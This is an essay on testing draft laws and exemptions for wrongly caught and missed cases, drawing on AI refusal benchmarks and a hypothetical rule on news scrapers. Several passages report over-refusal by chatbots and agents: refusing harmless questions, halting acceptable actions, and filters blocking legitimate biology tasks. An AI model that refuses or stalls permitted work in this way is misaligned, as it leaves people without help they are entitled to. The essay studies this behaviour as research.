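Exemptions let a legislature keep a broad rule that misses few dangerous cases while allowing uses it knows to be harmless. How well they work depends on who has to act first.

| Exemption | Who acts first | Who decides | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export exception for security tools (2021) | the exporter, without applying | the exporter | none |
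| Return of Mythos 5 to US institutions (June 2026) | the government | the Commerce Secretary | two weeks |
| hCaptcha's accessibility cookie | the disabled user | the company's software | minutes |
| US exemptions for breaking digital locks | the people who need one | the Librarian of Congress | over a year |

hCaptcha, a company that supplies CAPTCHAs, has let disabled people register an email address and receive a cookie, a small file in the browser, that lets them skip its picture puzzles. This is quick and free. But the user has to know that it exists and allow cookies from other sites, which some browsers block by default. Registering also tells a company that the user is probably disabled, the kind of disclosure that the web's accessibility standards try to avoid.

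The exemption process in US copyright law is the slowest scheme in the table and has the longest record. Since 1998 the law has forbidden people to break the digital locks on books, films and software, even for many lawful purposes. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants temporary exemptions. Groups representing blind people first obtained one for reading locked e-books aloud in 2003, and they have had to seek its renewal at each review since. In 2010 the head of the Copyright Office recommended refusing it because its supporters had not supplied enough evidence, but the Librarian granted it. Since 2018 a simpler procedure has applied to uncontested renewals.

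In 2021 scholars won an exemption for computer analysis of books and films, but only for those working with non-profit universities that keep the copies secure. In the next round, which took about 16 months and ended in October 2024, the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, concluding that their difficulties came mainly from the platforms' own control of access. This reasoning may have been correct, but the refusal left the testers without a remedy.

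An exemption that takes 16 months to decide is no use to a student whose project lasts one semester, and an exemption granted to universities doesn't help a researcher who has no university. Verification can exclude legitimate tools on the web in a similar way. Cloudflare's policy for its list of verified bots has required a minimum amount of traffic, so that the company can recognise the bot in its data. A crawler that makes only a few requests a day to avoid burdening websites could fail that test.

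Approval rates don't count people who never apply for an exemption. Suppose a rule restricts 1,000 harmless tools and 100 dangerous ones. If the owners of 300 harmless tools apply for exemptions and officials approve 270, the approval rate is 90%, but 73% of the harmless tools are still restricted. If officials also approve ten dangerous tools by mistake, the share of restricted tools that are dangerous rises only from about 9% to 11%, and the number of dangerous tools restricted falls from 100 to 90.

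## How to measure both errors in a draft rule

The 1,000 harmless tools in that calculation are hypothetical. A drafter would need real ones, and a way to find out which of them the rule's wording covers. AI researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem since 2023. They give chatbots a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, then count how often the chatbots refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one.

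### Paired tests of refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful ones. The harmful questions were made by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) became "kill a person". The second set is necessary because a chatbot that answers everything would get a perfect score on the first.

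Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. Without Meta's standing instructions, it refused 14%. A Mistral model refused almost none, but it also answered the most harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, refusing 6.4% of the harmless questions and all but one of the harmful ones. Researchers still use the test, for instance in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).

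Later tests control the comparison more tightly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differ only in the target protein, which ranges from an ordinary human one to one linked to a dangerous germ or toxin. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the requests. Because a high rate may only mean that a model refuses everything, the paper also reports Youden's J, which is recall minus the share of harmless requests wrongly refused. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

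*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented dangerous tasks in which the hazard appears only in the attached data, such as a file that encodes a toxin. Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), and nearly all of them refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks than of the dangerous ones. Most refusals came from filters that screened the request before the model had reasoned about it, and making such a filter stricter blocks more legitimate tasks along with more dangerous ones.

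Models differ in more than strictness. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with published weights and found almost no relationship between how often a model wrongly refused harmless requests and how often it wrongly answered harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one test and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. A Qwen model had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful, so wrong answers to harmful requests are harder to measure.

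*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop or go ahead when they are about to do something with consequences, such as sending a payment. Some of its scenarios are based on public scandals, and some of these have "mirrors" that look the same but include evidence that clears the action. In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. In the mirror, a single notice has passed every legal check. All 30 model set-ups stopped the first action, and 24 wrongly stopped the second. Over the whole test, models held 28.1% of acceptable actions and allowed 1.0% of unacceptable ones. These rates depend on who decides what is acceptable, and they became 41.1% and 0.36% when the majority view of three raters replaced the original labels.

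Invented cases may also miss how people really write. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an official contest. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused more often when students said they had permission. Every request was legitimate, so the study measures only over-inclusion.

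### From requests to rules

The same design works for a draft rule if systems, tools or people replace the requests. The main difference is that a chatbot produces its own verdicts, while a rule needs readers to apply it, and readers disagree. A drafter therefore has to test how readers apply the rule as well as its wording.

The closest experiment on wording comes from a company whose software checks AI coding agents' actions against written rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested AI models on 2,643 proposed actions, including harmless ones that resemble hazards, such as a trial run of a deletion, and some that nobody could label from the information given. When each rule was one sentence long, the eight best models caught 85% to 90% of the hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of the harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't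 cover increased the share of hazards caught for all 23 models compared and reduced false alarms for 21. One model went from catching 89.3% of the hazards to 98.2%, and from interrupting 30.6% of the harmless actions to 4.8%.

Rewording a rule usually reduces one error but increases the other. Here both fell because the examples showed where the boundary was. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because the correct answers were based on a longer rulebook and the examples supplied details from it that the one-sentence definitions had left out. A legislature whose members have not agreed on the details has no such rulebook.

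Readers can agree on what a rule means and still be wrong. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five AI models apply 56 principles for chatbot behaviour to real conversations. For 20 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Small changes to five especially ambiguous principles removed most of the disagreement, but one change turned a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it. An answer that never mentions torture arguably breaks the first version but clearly satisfies the second. He, Nadeem and colleagues had seven people check whether revisions had changed the meaning, and they warn that consistent readings may still not match the rule-maker's intent.

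*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes an automated search for ambiguity in which one program revises a set of rules while another looks for cases that remain unclear. The revised rules produced fewer inconsistent verdicts on 500 new cases and specified which rule takes priority and which cases are exempt.

Human readers are cheaper to recruit than Diver expected in 1983. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that paid Americans $6 each to apply two campus speech policies to 20 real disputes. The task typically took 18 minutes. Thirty people rated each of 20 policies, so the payments came to about $1,800. The study measures disagreement about each dispute as 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the average verdict that the policy allows the conduct. The result is 0 if everyone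 agrees and 1 if they split evenly. Simulated raters cost even less, but their rankings of the policies correlated only moderately with the human rankings (0.48).

### Twenty web tools

Suppose a legislature wants to stop companies from collecting news articles for commercial AI training without a licence. The drafter writes down this target risk first, so that people who disagree about the aim don't argue about the wording instead. Staff then list 20 automated tools that visit news sites. Eight do what the legislature wants to stop. The other 12 include a web archive, a link checker, a screen reader that fetches pages through a server, and a university crawler that runs the same software as one of the eight.

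Several people now apply each draft to all 20 tools without knowing the intended answers. They should include some who would have to comply, such as a university lawyer, and some who would enforce the law. They mark each tool as covered, not covered or undecided. If the drafter uses the results to improve the wording, a fresh set of tools has to supply the final score. Suppose the majority verdicts come out like this:

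| Draft wording | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All automated access | 8 | 12 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| A list of bot names | 5 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 63% |
| Collection for commercial AI training | 7 | 3 | 1 | 70% | 88% |

The first wording wrongly catches nine more tools than the third and misses one fewer, so it is better only if one miss does more harm than nine wrong catches. The name list is better than the use-based wording only if a miss does less than half as much harm as a wrong catch, which few supporters of the law would accept.

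Majority verdicts can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose the raters split over two of the ten tools that the use-based wording catches, one unwanted and one harmless. If courts later decide that the law covers neither, recall falls to 75% and precision rises to 75%. The drafter should publish both sets of figures, the number of undecided cases and a measure of agreement such as kappa. The sample is also small. If the eight unwanted tools were a random sample of a larger group, catching seven would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

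A test set usually contains a much larger share of unwanted tools than the real world does, which changes both precision and the break-even ratio. The use-based wording catches 88% of the unwanted tools and 25% of the harmless ones. If only one tool in 100 were unwanted and those rates held, its precision would be about 3%, and the broad wording would be better only if a miss were worse than about 590 wrong catches. The break-even ratio of nine is right only if the 20 tools are all there are, or a fair sample. A drafter therefore needs a rough count of real tools as well as a test set.

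#### Weights and evasion

Some wrong catches do more harm than others. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) judges each request partly by how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users make it. Similarly, a drafter could count the web archive as five ordinary tools because so many people rely on it. If the archive is one of the nine extra tools that the broad wording catches, those nine count as 13, and the broad wording is better only if a miss does more harm than 13 ordinary wrong catches. Serdar and Mertayak weight misses by how hard the action is to reverse, from one for a minor step to four for something nearly permanent.

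The drafter should then ask someone to play the operators of the eight unwanted tools and look for the easiest way to avoid the rule. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) do this for the EU's AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They look for ways to escape the law's scope, qualify for its exemptions, or move into its less regulated categories. For example, a company might have a person approve a system's output, then argue that the system is no longer autonomous enough to count as AI. Their example of exploiting an exemption is Japan's use of a scientific research clause to keep killing about 330 whales a year.

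In the web example, an operator can get off the name list by renaming its scraper. If three of the five listed scrapers are renamed, recall drops to 25%. The use-based wording is hard to enforce for a different reason: a site's owner can see the visits but not what happens to the copies. Suppose nobody can verify the purpose of three of the seven unwanted tools this wording catches, and their operators ignore the law. The use-based wording then misses four tools instead of one, and the broad wording is better if a miss does more harm than 2.25 wrong catches. But if the same three operators would also evade the broad wording by disguising their scrapers as browsers, the threshold returns to nine. The choice depends on whether automation is easier to detect than purpose, which the drafter can test on a few real websites.

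#### After adoption

The law should set a date for reviewing these estimates, and an agency should collect evidence from the first day. It can count exemption requests, withdrawn products and complaints, and record how long each request takes. These counts would miss an archive that stopped collecting without telling anyone, but the agency could find some of those losses by asking the operators of the original 12 harmless tools each year what they have changed. To estimate recall, it also has to examine a random sample of tools that the law does not cover, because people can't report scrapers they haven't noticed.

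### Governments that have tested drafts

Germany has tested building-law bills on the officials who would apply them. According to *Planspiel zur BauGB-Novelle erfolgreich abgeschlossen* (2024), a press release from the housing and urban development association vhw, six municipalities and two research bodies spent nine months examining a federal bill that the cabinet approved in September 2024. In an earlier simulation, in 2016 and 2017, the municipalities unanimously criticised a clause that let towns fast-track housing on undeveloped land at their edges. The clause contradicted the law's aim of building inside towns first. The landscape architects' association bdla reported that an expert presented the findings to a parliamentary committee. Parliament adopted the clause anyway, and in 2023 the Federal Administrative Court held that it broke EU law on environmental assessment.

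Meta ran the nearest equivalent for AI through its Open Loop programme, in partnership with Estonian ministries and Malta's digital authority. In June and July 2022, 62 people from more than 50 AI companies commented on the clarity and workability of selected articles of the draft AI Act. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023, both of Meta) reports six recommendations from the exercise. Meta and the participants all had an interest in a lighter law, so the exercise was much more likely to find over-inclusion than gaps. It also asked participants for their views on the text instead of having them apply it. appliedAI's sorting study did have people apply the draft, but it measured only how many systems the draft covered.

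The AI Act requires regulatory sandboxes, which The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes as controlled settings where companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. These sandboxes test products against an existing law rather than testing a draft rule. No government appears to have published precision and recall figures for an AI rule before adopting it.

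### What resists measurement

Errors are hardest to measure when a rule targets rare disasters. If a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that its program for screening genetic engineering plans for hazards refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about 1%, even assuming the plans resemble a random sample. To show that a rule misses fewer than one dangerous system in 10,000, a drafter would need to test about 30,000 dangerous systems with no misses. For the worst harms there may be only a handful of real examples, or none, and an invented test set covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

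A test set can't include real tools that nobody has built. A drafter can add hypothetical ones, but if a broad rule discourages a student from starting a new kind of archive, nobody will know how useful it would have been. Test sets also become outdated as technology changes. One from 2022 would have contained few AI shopping agents.

People may also disagree about what belongs on the list of harms. Weidener and colleagues put a request for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin in their riskiest group. Wintermute and colleagues count a request for molecules that bind cobra venom as routine because it resembles work on antivenom. A model that refused both requests would gain credit on the first test and lose it on the second. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that a practical test cannot prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals.

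The same dispute could arise over the web archive, because AI companies might take articles from its copies. If the legislature counted the archive as a ninth unwanted tool and the use-based wording did not cover it, that wording would miss two tools. The broad wording would then be better if one miss did more harm than four wrong catches, where before it had to do more harm than nine. The drafter can't settle this by collecting more data, but can publish the result under both labels.

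Defenders of measurement reply that a legislature makes these guesses whether or not it writes them down. If it chooses "all automated access" over the use-based wording, it is acting as though a miss is worse than nine wrong catches. Publishing the figure lets a librarian object that it is too high and a publisher object that it is too low. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a published guess can mislead people in ways that a vague impression doesn't. Whoever chooses the test cases has a lot of control over the result. Dropping five of the 12 harmless tools from the test would raise the broad wording's precision from 40% to 53% with no change to the rule. Dong and colleagues also warn that officials could use simulated raters to give a "veneer of stakeholder consultation" to a process in which they consulted nobody.

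Publishing every test case is not always safe. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to most of their tasks because the dangerous ones might help someone cause harm. A published list would also show evaders where a rule is weak. An independent reviewer could check a secret test set, but the public would have to trust the reviewer.

Politicians may also avoid a number because, as Diver noted, precise wording exposes disagreements. Dong and colleagues studied online discussions of ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and found that more ambiguous proposals did not attract broader support across opposing groups. But simulated raters scored the ambiguity, and the voters were members of the public judging short statements, not legislators bargaining over a bill, so vagueness may still help a law pass.
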